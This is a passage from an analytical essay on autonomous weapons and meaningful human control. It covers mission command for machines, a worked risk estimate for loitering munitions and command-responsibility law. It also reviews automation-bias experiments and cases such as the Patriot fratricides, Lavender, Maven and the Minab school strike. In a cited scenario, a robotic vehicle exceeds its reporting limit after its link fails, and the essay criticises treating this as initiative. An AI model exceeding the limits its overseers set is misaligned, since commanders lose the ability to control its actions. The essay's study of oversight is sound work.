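So the person who judges the target need not be the person who releases the bomb. In Ekelhof's example, though, somebody did judge it.

### Mission command with a machine as the subordinate

Armies have a well-developed method for giving up control while keeping command. The superior states the aim, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. English-speaking armies call this mission command, and German officers called it *Auftragstaktik*. Simonetti and Tripodi trace it to Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, a nineteenth-century Prussian general who gave his commanders broad directives instead of detailed orders because battlefields had become so large.

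Adam Ropelewski, in the Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026), sets out the US Army's seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. The commander's intent is a short statement of what the operation is for and how it should end. When a plan no longer works, a subordinate shows disciplined initiative by departing from it to serve that intent. Ropelewski wants AI to support human leaders who work this way, and warns that relying on it too much could weaken their initiative.

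The phrase "meaningful human command" comes from *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023). Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, starts from the limits of human attention. People can't follow a machine that reacts faster than they can think, stay alert while an underwater vehicle slowly crosses an ocean, or watch every member of a swarm. Devitt therefore argues that they should make decisions beforehand, in an "advance control directive".

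Devitt's model is the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Before authorizing a directive, commanders would work with the system in exercises and simulations, slowed down for fast machines and sped up for slow ones.

The rehearsals are a good idea whatever one thinks of the directives. But a commander who issues a directive is deciding about other people's lives, unlike a patient who signs a care directive about their own body. A doctor can also read the patient's directive at the bedside and judge whether it fits the case, but nobody is there to do this when an autonomous weapon applies its directive.

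In April 2026, Hepworth and colleagues, four researchers in Australia, proposed replacing meaningful human control with meaningful human command. The machine would be a subordinate under mission command. The commander would give it an intent and limits, and the machine would decide how to carry out the task and could split it up and delegate parts to other machines. Robots would also have the equivalent of a rank, to show what they are fit to do.

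They justify the change by arguing that close supervision defeats the purpose of autonomy, slows decisions down, and depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam. They add that armies already assign responsibility through command. In their view, every use of such a weapon follows from a chain of human decisions, so there is no real accountability gap.

They illustrate the model with a story. A soldier lies unconscious after an attack, and no aircraft can come. The commander gives a robotic ground vehicle spoken orders to take the soldier to a field hospital, and chooses one of the three routes it proposes. If a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must report back with a recommendation. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves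 it later, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

Nobody in this story uses the vehicle to apply force. If an ambulance exceeds its limit, it arrives a little late. A weapon with the same latitude might search 7 per cent beyond its assigned area. If that area were 400 square kilometres, the weapon would search another 28 that nobody had checked for schools. The vehicle also exceeds its limit just when the link fails and that limit is the commander's only remaining influence. Hepworth and colleagues count this as disciplined initiative, but it would be a serious defect in a weapon.

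Their case against meaningful human control also relies on defining it narrowly, as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. Horowitz and Scharre's account requires less. Heather Roff, who worked on the idea with Article 36, argues at the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law that even the earliest version did not require physical control of the weapon. Roff counts the procedures and doctrines people use to manage war as part of human control. If Roff is right, meaningful human command is largely a loose version of meaningful human control.

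### What a lieutenant can do that a munition cannot

Hepworth and colleagues admit that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, does not apply to a machine, because the machine can't trust its commander even though the commander can have confidence in it. They think a machine can achieve a limited, functional kind of shared understanding, but they report that researchers have yet to define or measure what a machine understands.

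These gaps matter most when an order no longer fits the situation. Suppose a commander tells a lieutenant to silence the enemy's radars so that friendly aircraft can cross at noon. The lieutenant finds one of the radars on the roof of a hospital. She knows why the radars matter, so she might jam this one for ten minutes, ask for instructions or refuse to attack. If she hears that the flight has been cancelled, she will realize that the attack no longer serves its purpose. A munition that homes in on radar signals continues searching, because it contains a description of the target but no information about the purpose of the attack.

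Human lieutenants are also less reliable in some respects, because they panic, misread maps and take revenge. Filler reports the argument that well-designed machines would follow the laws of war more consistently than frightened soldiers, and replies that a consistent machine can still do the wrong thing when circumstances differ from its training. Both points seem right. A good machine will probably keep to a boundary on a map more exactly than any lieutenant, but it adapts much less well to cases its designers did not foresee. The commander can compensate only by setting limits within which few such cases will arise.

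Releasing autonomous munitions is in some ways the opposite of mission command. Simonetti and Tripodi worry that networks will lead commanders to direct every unit themselves, like chess players, instead of guiding subordinates like coaches. Autonomous munitions could centralize decisions in this way even without a network, because whoever writes the target description decides in advance what all of them will attack, and does so in more detail than Prussian generals tried to put in their orders.

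### Forty munitions over 400 square kilometres

The following mission and its figures are invented. A commander releases 40 loitering munitions over a 20-by-20-kilometre area to find and destroy enemy radars over six hours. Each munition detects radar signals, compares them with a library of known types and dives at the source of any match.

The square also contains 50 civilian radars, at small airports and weather stations and on fishing boats. A munition that examines one of these has a 2 per cent chance of attacking it. For simplicity, suppose that the munitions examine each civilian radar once during the six hours, and that all 40 munitions find something to attack.

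Suppose also that the radio link works and that one supervisor can veto each attack. Forty attacks in six hours leave an average of nine minutes for each. That is plenty, but the attacks may not come evenly. If the enemy expects an air raid, many of its radars may switch on at once.

| When the 40 attacks come | Attacks per hour | Seconds per attack |
|---|---|---|
| Over six hours | 6.7 | 540 |
| Within one hour | 40 | 90 |
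| Within ten minutes | 240 | 15 |
| Within two minutes | 1,200 | 3 |

Averages also make the supervisor's job look easier than it is. If attacks come at random moments, at an average rate of 40 an hour, or one every 90 seconds, the chance that the next one follows within 30 seconds is 1 − e^(−30/90), or about 28 per cent. If the enemy jams the link, the supervisor cannot intervene.

The expected number of attacks on civilian radars is the number of such radars multiplied by the error rate:

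50 × 0.02 = 1.

An army that flew 100 of these missions should expect about 100 mistaken attacks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a single mission is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent.

The munitions' errors may well not be independent, because all 40 run the same software, whereas 40 lieutenants would make different mistakes. If the 50 civilian radars were all the same model, the munitions might attack none of them in 98 missions out of 100 and dozens in the other two. The average number attacked per mission would be much the same, but the commander would be taking a small risk of disaster.

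The estimate also leaves out enemy radars near civilians. A munition that destroys a military radar beside a school has recognized its target correctly, but the attack may still be unlawful.

Tighter limits improve some of these figures. The next table assumes that all the radars and the attacks on them are spread evenly over the square and the six hours. In the last row, the munitions target a single type of military radar, which accounts for a quarter of the attacks and resembles only five of the civilian radars.

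| Mission | Attacks | Seconds per attack, if evenly spread | Expected attacks on civilian radars |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 40 | 540 | 1.0 |
| A square of 10 km by 10 km | 10 | 2,160 | 0.25 |
| One hour instead of six | 6.7 | 540 | 0.17 |
| One type of radar | 10 | 2,160 | 0.1 |

A shorter mission gives the supervisor no more time for each attack, because the number of attacks falls in proportion to the hours. It does reduce the number of mistakes and keep the commander's information more current. Article 36 (2016) notes that people and objects enter and leave an area, and that the commander's own intent may change after the launch. It concludes that in any given environment, a larger area and a longer mission mean less human control.

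With all three limits together, the commander should expect one attack on a civilian radar in about 240 missions. But the munitions would find an average of only 0.4 targets per mission, too few to justify sending 40 munitions. An army that wants tight limits has to accept fewer hits or learn more about where the targets are before it launches.

### From decisive people to controlled attacks

The mission over the large square fits the thesis that people decide wars. Engineers designed the munitions, a staff planned the mission, and a commander weighed the risks and ordered the release. If the radars stop transmitting and the aircraft get through, people will have won by combining well with their weapons.

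But if there is no supervisor, or the link fails, no person judges individual targets. People can therefore be decisive in a war without controlling each attack. Adding a supervisor would involve a person in each attack again, but the thesis doesn't require one.

Mao's thesis that people, not weapons, decide wars supports human control over each attack only with a further premise, that a person must judge each attack on a particular target in the circumstances at the time. But that premise requires human control by itself, whether or not Mao's thesis is true. A Chinese officer who wants a person to approve each strike therefore needs a reason other than Mao's thesis.

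The laws of war place duties on the people who plan or decide on an attack. Article 36 argues that, because of these duties, a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a fresh human judgment and some means of acting on it, however good its software is.

The Geneva Academy also calls for "active and constant" human control over every individual attack, though it would accept frequent, periodic control instead of continuous control. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), Annett and Giordano of the US National Defense University want immediate human evaluation and approval when a system designates and engages targets. They accept that this will take time, and argue that the delay allows better judgment. Among the Chinese writers in CNA's survey, perhaps only the unidentified one who wants people in control throughout the OODA loop asks for as much human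 control.

The premise is unclear because it depends on what counts as one attack. If one attack can include several targets, as Article 36 accepts, a commander could treat the whole six-hour mission as one attack and judge it at release. That would satisfy the premise even if no one considered any particular radar. Article 36 warns that autonomy could broaden the idea of an attack until human legal judgment means very little. It insists on some boundary in space, time or concept, but does not say how many kilometres or hours are too many.

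### Is a well-bounded release enough?

Filler replies that a commander can exercise enough control in advance. If a commander authorizes a system to attack certain categories of target within defined limits, and the system stays within them, the commander remains responsible for the attacks despite having delegated their execution. Filler adds the condition that nobody may use a system unless they can reliably understand how it behaves in the place where they send it. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), American diplomats in Geneva similarly stress that commanders set the mission's parameters.

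Miller (2021) argues in *Command Responsibility* that commanders must be able to understand what the weapon can and can't do and explain this to their forces. They must also be able to limit at least where and when it operates, and to investigate when it does something unexpected. Some of the strictest critics want similar requirements for the weapons they would allow. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) proposes prohibiting systems that target people and requiring users of permitted systems to understand them and control where and for how long they are used.

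Commanding some missions clearly amounts to controlling each attack. For example, a commander might send munitions to spend half an hour looking for one type of naval radar over ten square kilometres of open sea, just after a patrol aircraft has searched the area and found only warships. Someone who then looked at each target would learn almost nothing that the commander did not already know, so the commander's one judgment covers all the attacks.

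In the original mission, by contrast, the commander knows that about one attack in 40 will probably hit a civilian radar, but not which one. This differs from the error rate of shells, which sometimes miss but are aimed at something a person has judged to be a target. Here the error is in the choice of target, and the commander has accepted a rate of wrong choices without judging any of them.

A practical test is how often a person who looked at each target just before impact would call off the attack. Commanding the mission amounts to controlling each attack if the commander has good evidence at the time of release that this would almost never happen. A rate of about one in 40 would be too high. People will still disagree about how rare is rare enough, but they can settle much of the rest by testing the weapon and studying the area.

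### Why command responsibility fits machines badly

Command also means answering for the result, and the law has a doctrine for this. Under command responsibility, a superior can be guilty because of crimes that subordinates committed. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, finds three elements common to the legal definitions:

1. The people who committed the crimes were the superior's subordinates.
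2. The superior knew about the crimes, or had to know by the standard that applies. For military commanders at the International Criminal Court, that standard is "should have known".
3. The superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

Spadaro argues that an autonomous weapon cannot be a commander's subordinate. When courts decide whether someone was really a superior, they consider powers such as issuing orders, promoting people and disciplining them. A commander can withdraw a munition or confine it to an area, but this is true of any weapon, including a rifle, so it does not make the munition a subordinate.

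The doctrine also applies only if the subordinate has committed a crime, which generally requires intent and knowledge. A munition that destroys a weather station by mistake has neither. It can't be punished, so its commander could never fulfil the duty to punish.

If the operator had no idea that the munition would attack the weather station, the operator has probably committed no war crime, in which case the operator's superior is not liable for one. Under the International Criminal Court's general rule, knowing that something will happen means being virtually certain of it. The 64 per cent chance of a mistaken attack in the invented mission is well below that, though some war crimes have a lower standard.

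Other lawyers want to extend the doctrine. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, whom Spadaro criticizes, think it is enough that the machine carries out the physical part of the crime. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders would have to intervene before these systems cause a violation and to "train" them, which means designing, testing and updating them properly. The duty to discipline would not apply in the same way, and investigators would have to rely on the system's records. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers and procurement officers as commanders.

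Their proposal would give everyone involved a strong reason to test the weapon, but they acknowledge that commanders may struggle to foresee what an opaque system will do, or to stop a fast one in time. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) makes this its main objection to the "should have known" standard, which presumes that the commander could have foreseen the behaviour. Spadaro cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's view that convicting commanders for a weapon's actions would be unjust when they can neither predict nor punish those actions.

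The objection is weaker where the army has tested the weapon. A commander who knows that the error rate is 2 per cent and that there are 50 civilian radars in the area can expect the weapon to attack about one of them by mistake. If nobody has measured the error rate in similar conditions, the commander can know that too, and is at fault for releasing the munitions anyway. It seems simpler to hold the commander directly responsible for that decision than to treat the weapon as a subordinate who committed a crime. Spadaro also prefers to ensure that someone has enough control over the weapon to be directly responsible.

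However, direct responsibility also has a gap. Those who plan and decide on attacks must take precautions, but Spadaro notes that failing to do so is not in itself an international crime, though the state may be responsible. A careless commander might therefore lose command, like the sleeping captain, without facing an international court.

Command responsibility becomes more useful after the munitions first hit a weather station by mistake, because the operators and their superiors then know that it can happen. If an operator keeps launching them with the intent or knowledge that a war crime requires, a human subordinate has committed a crime, and a superior who allowed it may also be liable. To avoid this, the superior may have to withdraw the munitions until engineers have corrected the fault. The engineers must first find out why the software mistook a weather radar for an enemy one,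 so Miller's demand for weapons that commanders can investigate becomes important.

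## How well people supervise weapons and targeting software in practice

A person who looks at every target before an attack can prevent a mistake only by noticing it and then acting. Automation bias and algorithm aversion both get in the way. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence should raise doubt, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject such advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment. Researchers have tested both many times in aviation and medicine, but much less often in military tasks.

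### Experiments on military tasks

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw ten aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of each one's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. A "team member", described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave advice, and participants could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

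Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of cases overall. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 19 per cent for people with the least familiarity with AI, 29 per cent for those with moderate familiarity and 22 per cent for those with the most. People with moderate familiarity apparently trust AI more than the other two groups do.

These figures count right and wrong advice together, so they measure how much the advice influenced people, not how often it misled them. They also understate that influence, because random advice contradicts a person only about half the time. If hardly anyone changed an answer that the adviser had just confirmed, participants changed their answers in roughly 46 per cent of disagreements.

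*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were no older than 25 and had attended university. On the easier aircraft, where anyone could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the comparison group.

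Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely above chance. The estimate adjusts for practice scores, but the groups differed in other ways, and the surveys were three years apart. As a commander would want, the cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. That description made almost no difference to the public.

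Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make aversion a far bigger problem than bias. They probably miscounted. The advice was correct in only about half the trials, so people would have had to reject roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The figure seems to include everyone who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

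Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) made the advice much harder to check in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Their participants, 135 in a laboratory and 423 online, saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot said it could make mistakes, and its opinions were in fact random.

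When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their judgment 58 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online, so they would have done better without the robot. They never learned which of their answers were right, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real targeting, but an officer who relies on a vague impression and rarely learns what a strike hit is in a similar position.

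Machines may be no more persuasive than humans. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre with an assistant that gathered intelligence and validated targets. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a human for 21. The cadets then had to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in a fictional war, and the assistant recommended the choice with the fewest deaths overall, which sacrificed the civilians. About 48 per cent of cadets changed their answer, and the share was almost the same whether the assistant was a robot or a human.

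The assistant then recommended the opposite, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers the first time changed them again. No comparison group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway. Still, officers might not judge much more independently if an army replaced the software with a confident human analyst.

In most of these experiments the adviser was wrong about half the time. Real software may be right far more often, which makes trusting it more reasonable but can also make the remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more such errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

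### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friend from foe, and partly to an organization that relied on the automatic settings by default.

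In its 2004 summary of the Tornado inquiry, the British defence ministry reported that the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery was one of the supposed missile's possible targets, and the crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had limited contact with other units. The investigators thought that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

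In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre describes the second accident. The officer in charge saw what looked like a ballistic missile and ordered the launchers brought to readiness, but did not order anyone to fire. The officer still expected to make the final decision. However, the battery was in automatic mode, so a launcher fired by itself once it was ready.

Investigators have established the deaths, the wrong classification and how the crew was trained, but they are less sure why the Tornado's identification signal failed to reach the battery. A person was supervising the weapon in both cases, but the crew had little outside information and instructions to trust the screen, and a minute was not enough time to recognize the error.

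### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is Israeli software that helps intelligence officers identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, but does not fire weapons. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. The officers said the army had checked a sample, found that about 10 per cent of the identifications were wrong, and approved the system anyway. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, which according to the report was mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

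*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect a loss of control over AI, overstates the evidence when it repeats the 20-second figure as a documented case of empty oversight. The figure comes from anonymous testimony, and outsiders cannot compare it with the army's records.

In a statement that the *Guardian* printed in April 2024, the Israeli army denied the central claim, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, Kahn and colleagues say that the claim about seconds was "likely incorrect" and that the results reflected the level of confidence that human commanders were willing to accept in an identification.

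The dispute is therefore mainly about how long officers spent on each name, not whether the software exists. If they took 20 seconds, the review was close to worthless, because an officer who confirms only that a target is a man cannot tell whether he is a police officer or has inherited a fighter's phone. If they took longer but commanders had set a low standard of proof, the reviewers may have followed their instructions exactly, and the error lay in the standard. With a 10 per cent error rate, a list of 37,000 names would contain 3,700 wrong ones, although the army did not attack everyone on it.

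### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System combines satellite images and other intelligence, uses image recognition to pick out possible targets, and presents them to officers. Kahn and colleagues write that, before 2026, a team of 20 in an American corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Newsweek reported in "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026) that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

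On the first day of that war, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children. President Trump blamed Iran long before the American investigation finished.

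The Pentagon has still not published an explanation of the Iran school strike. It opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members who took part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which also cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. Members of Congress pressed for the inquiry's results on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Newsweek was still waiting for the results on 26 November.

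Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which cited officials involved in the unpublished inquiry. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarizes its findings as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. The cuts had severely weakened the office responsible for protecting civilians. Erfan's headline names only AI, which is one of several causes listed. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

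Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (Outlook India, September 2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who commanded American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. He was giving his opinion, not reporting a finding of the inquiry.

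All these accounts could be true. The software might have turned an old record into a recommendation without malfunctioning, and an officer might have approved it. If that officer checked the recommendation against the same outdated images, the check would not have caught the error. A recent picture of the building, or a colleague whose job was to look for schools on the target list, could have saved the children.

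Lack of time at the moment of firing is a less likely explanation here than it was for the Patriot crew, because buildings don't move and armies normally plan cruise missile strikes on them before launch. But an analyst who has to get through hundreds of buildings in a day may have little time for each. Nobody outside the Pentagon can say how long anyone spent on this one until it publishes its findings.

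### What drones in Ukraine do without an operator

Both sides in Ukraine use AI in their drones, mostly because jamming cuts the link between drone and pilot. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. For now, the autonomy Ukrainians describe mostly begins after a person has chosen the target.

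The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes the TFL-1, a module for one-way attack drones that locks on to a target the pilot has selected. Defense One (2026) reports the company's claim that the module makes a hit four times as likely. That can be true only where fewer than one drone in four hits its target without the module, which is plausible under heavy jamming. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian drones fly the last few hundred metres on their own. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 400 metres in about 14 seconds.

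Software also increasingly affects what the pilot notices. A user quoted by Radio Svoboda says the AI can detect a target a kilometre away and put a box around it before the person has seen it. The pilot still decides, but starts with the machine's suggestion, as participants did in some non-military experiments on automation bias.

Some Russian drones identify and select their own targets. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* says that Ukrainian forces intercepted one of them, a V2U strike drone, in October 2025. It says the Geran-4, which Russia unveiled in 2026, also detects and strikes targets on its own.

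| System | What it does without an operator | Who chooses the particular target |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drones with a module such as the TFL-1 | Follow the target and dive into it | The pilot, before the module takes over |
| Russian V2U | Searches, selects and strikes | The drone |
| Russian Geran-4, as Frontliner describes it | Detects and strikes | The drone |

On 2 December 2026, Russia struck Kyiv with drones that used an autonomous guidance system. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. The drones over Kyiv may not have done so, because autonomous guidance can also steer a drone, without satellite navigation, to a building that somebody chose in advance. Kryzhanivska also reports that analysts see Russia's recent daytime attacks as a way to train and calibrate autonomous systems for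 later attacks.

Headlines about AI-controlled weapons often blur this difference. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) announces the world's first ground robot mission under AI control, also on 2 December. The Ukrainian brigade was testing autonomous navigation, which does not involve choosing targets.

Evidence that Russian drones can pick their own targets is much easier to find than evidence of how often they do so, or how often they pick wrongly. Engineers can examine the software in a captured drone, but after an attack they usually cannot tell whether a person or the drone chose the target.

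### Petrov, the Vincennes and the comparison with machines

People who want human judgment in the loop often cite Stanislav Petrov. On 26 September 1983, Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when satellites indicated that an American missile had been launched, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radars had detected nothing. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

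Petrov's decision may have mattered less than it seems, because he had no authority to launch anything and his superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation. He later said he had been only about 50 percent sure that the alarm was false. If the attack had been real, nobody would cite his reasoning as an example of good judgment. But he did use knowledge about how a nuclear war would probably begin, and a warning system that reported only what its sensors detected could not have drawn on that knowledge.

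The opposite happened five years later, in July 1988, when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, who had the final say, rejected the identification under extreme stress. The navy's inquiry found that the ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while crew members reported a descending warplane.

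Recent tests by the US Air Force suggest that software can also outperform staff officers at planning. According to Nellis Air Force Base, people in a trial called DASH-3 took about 19 minutes to draw up courses of action, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best system's plans were viable. This compares the best system with typical people, and the Air Force designed and reported the test itself. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts the result with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors.

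In an earlier trial, DASH-2, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy on par with people's, according to the Department of War. No staff can review 300 solutions to one problem in any depth. In practice, officers would choose from a shortlist, and whoever ranked the solutions would largely determine the choice. The department adds that, in one case, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. Improving the software could therefore do more for the quality of decisions than adding reviewers.

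Neither the airliner nor the false alarm shows that people or machines are generally better judges. The best argument for using both is that they make different mistakes. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, a 2026 study of identity checks, cites research in which combining the judgments of people and algorithms was more accurate than using either alone. But in that research the person and the algorithm judged separately, whereas an officer who sees the machine's answer before confirming it is not making a separate judgment.

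### What makes supervision effective

Information from outside the software matters most to a reviewer's ability to catch its mistakes. In an invented example, software proposes 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong. One reviewer sees only the software's output and rejects five targets more or less at random. That leaves 95 targets, of which about 9.5 are wrong, so the error rate is still 10 per cent and the review has added only a signature. A second reviewer has fresh drone video, catches seven of the ten mistakes and wrongly rejects nine good targets. That leaves 84 targets, of which three are wrong, or 3.6 per cent, though losing the nine good targets is a real military disadvantage.

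Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer may help keep their judgment independent. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a 2026 study of face matching, found that wrong AI predictions sharply reduced people's accuracy, and cites preliminary evidence that deciding first reduces this effect. But deciding first isn't enough by itself. Holbrook's participants did so, and most still deferred to the robot, probably because they had only the memory of a half-second glimpse to weigh against the robot's answer.

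More time helps when new information can still arrive. Another minute would have helped the Patriot crew because the Tornado was changing course, and it would have helped Petrov because the radars were still searching for missiles. It would do little for an analyst with one old photograph. Long hours are also harmful. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 study of undersea threat detection, found that software that pointed out possible threats did not make alert operators more accurate. Tired operators became more confident in their false alarms.

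How much training helps depends on what it teaches. The Patriot crew's extensive training led them to trust the system. A general warning that AI makes mistakes helps somewhat. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a 2026 experiment with a simple image-sorting task, found that people who received wrong AI advice made errors on about a third of the affected images, compared with 4 per cent for unaided people. In a later phase, people who had been warned got 15 per cent of such images wrong, compared with 24 per cent for people who had not been warned and 6 per cent for people who had never had the AI's help.

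Officers probably need something more specific, such as examples of the tractors and war memorials that their own software has mistaken for guns. Horowitz and Kahn's results also suggest some caution about short introductory courses, since the people most willing to follow an AI were those who knew a little about it. Their survey cannot show that such a course would make officers more willing to follow an AI, but an army could easily test them before and after one.

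People must also be free to refuse, which is easier to write into a procedure than to achieve. Patriot crews are under pressure to fire because they may die within a minute if they wrongly hold fire, whereas wrongly firing kills someone else. An analyst who rejects a target may have to justify the decision to a commander who wants more targets, but does not have to justify an approval. *Signals in the Noise* lists this kind of culture, which rewards speed more than checking, among the reasons oversight fails even with a person in place. Kahn and colleagues add that if commanders write procedures that require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the commanders are at fault, not the operator.

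Armies could measure much of how well people supervise targeting software. Airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage X-rays and record how many the screeners miss. A targeting staff could similarly run exercises that mix known schools, clinics and empty buildings in with the proposed targets, and count how many of them its reviewers approve. If the reviewers approved nearly all of them, the army would learn before firing a missile that its human check does not work.

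## What national doctrines say about human judgment

An army needs to test human reviewers only if its rules call for them, and most published national policies on autonomous weapons do not require a person to review each attack. These policies use similar phrases about human judgment or control, but apply them to different weapons and at different stages, from design to launch.

### How the Pentagon sorts weapons

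The United States has unusually detailed public rules, set out in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. This version dates from January 2023. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

The directive sorts weapons mainly by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. *Autonomous* weapons select their own targets once activated. They include *operator-supervised* weapons, which let an operator stop an attack. A *semi-autonomous* weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still find and track possible targets, determine when to fire and steer itself to impact.

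The Pentagon counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a general class of target or even one model of tank. A brigade commander who sends 40 drones after "self-propelled guns" has therefore not selected a target under the Pentagon's definition, so the drones count as autonomous weapons.

*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the American think tank CNAS, describes weapons on both sides of the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous. The CBU-105 bomb, which American forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small warheads over an area of roughly 450 by 150 metres, and each warhead can select an armoured vehicle on its own. The Pentagon considers the bomb semi-autonomous because a person has chosen the group of vehicles to attack. LOCAAS, a munition designed after the 1991 Gulf War, could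 fly about 110 kilometres and then search 160 square kilometres for mobile missile launchers. It was autonomous because nobody had chosen a particular launcher. LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because Pentagon leaders thought it was too likely to attack the wrong thing.

The two weapons attack in much the same way. The main difference is how much a person knew beforehand about what the sensors would find.

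A weapon's category can also depend on how an army uses it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites the Altius, an American drone that can reportedly complete a whole mission with only supervision from an operator. Its maker's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision on each target. The drone is semi-autonomous when used that way, even if its software can do more.

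### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive's central rule is that designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Several more specific requirements support it:

- Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it.
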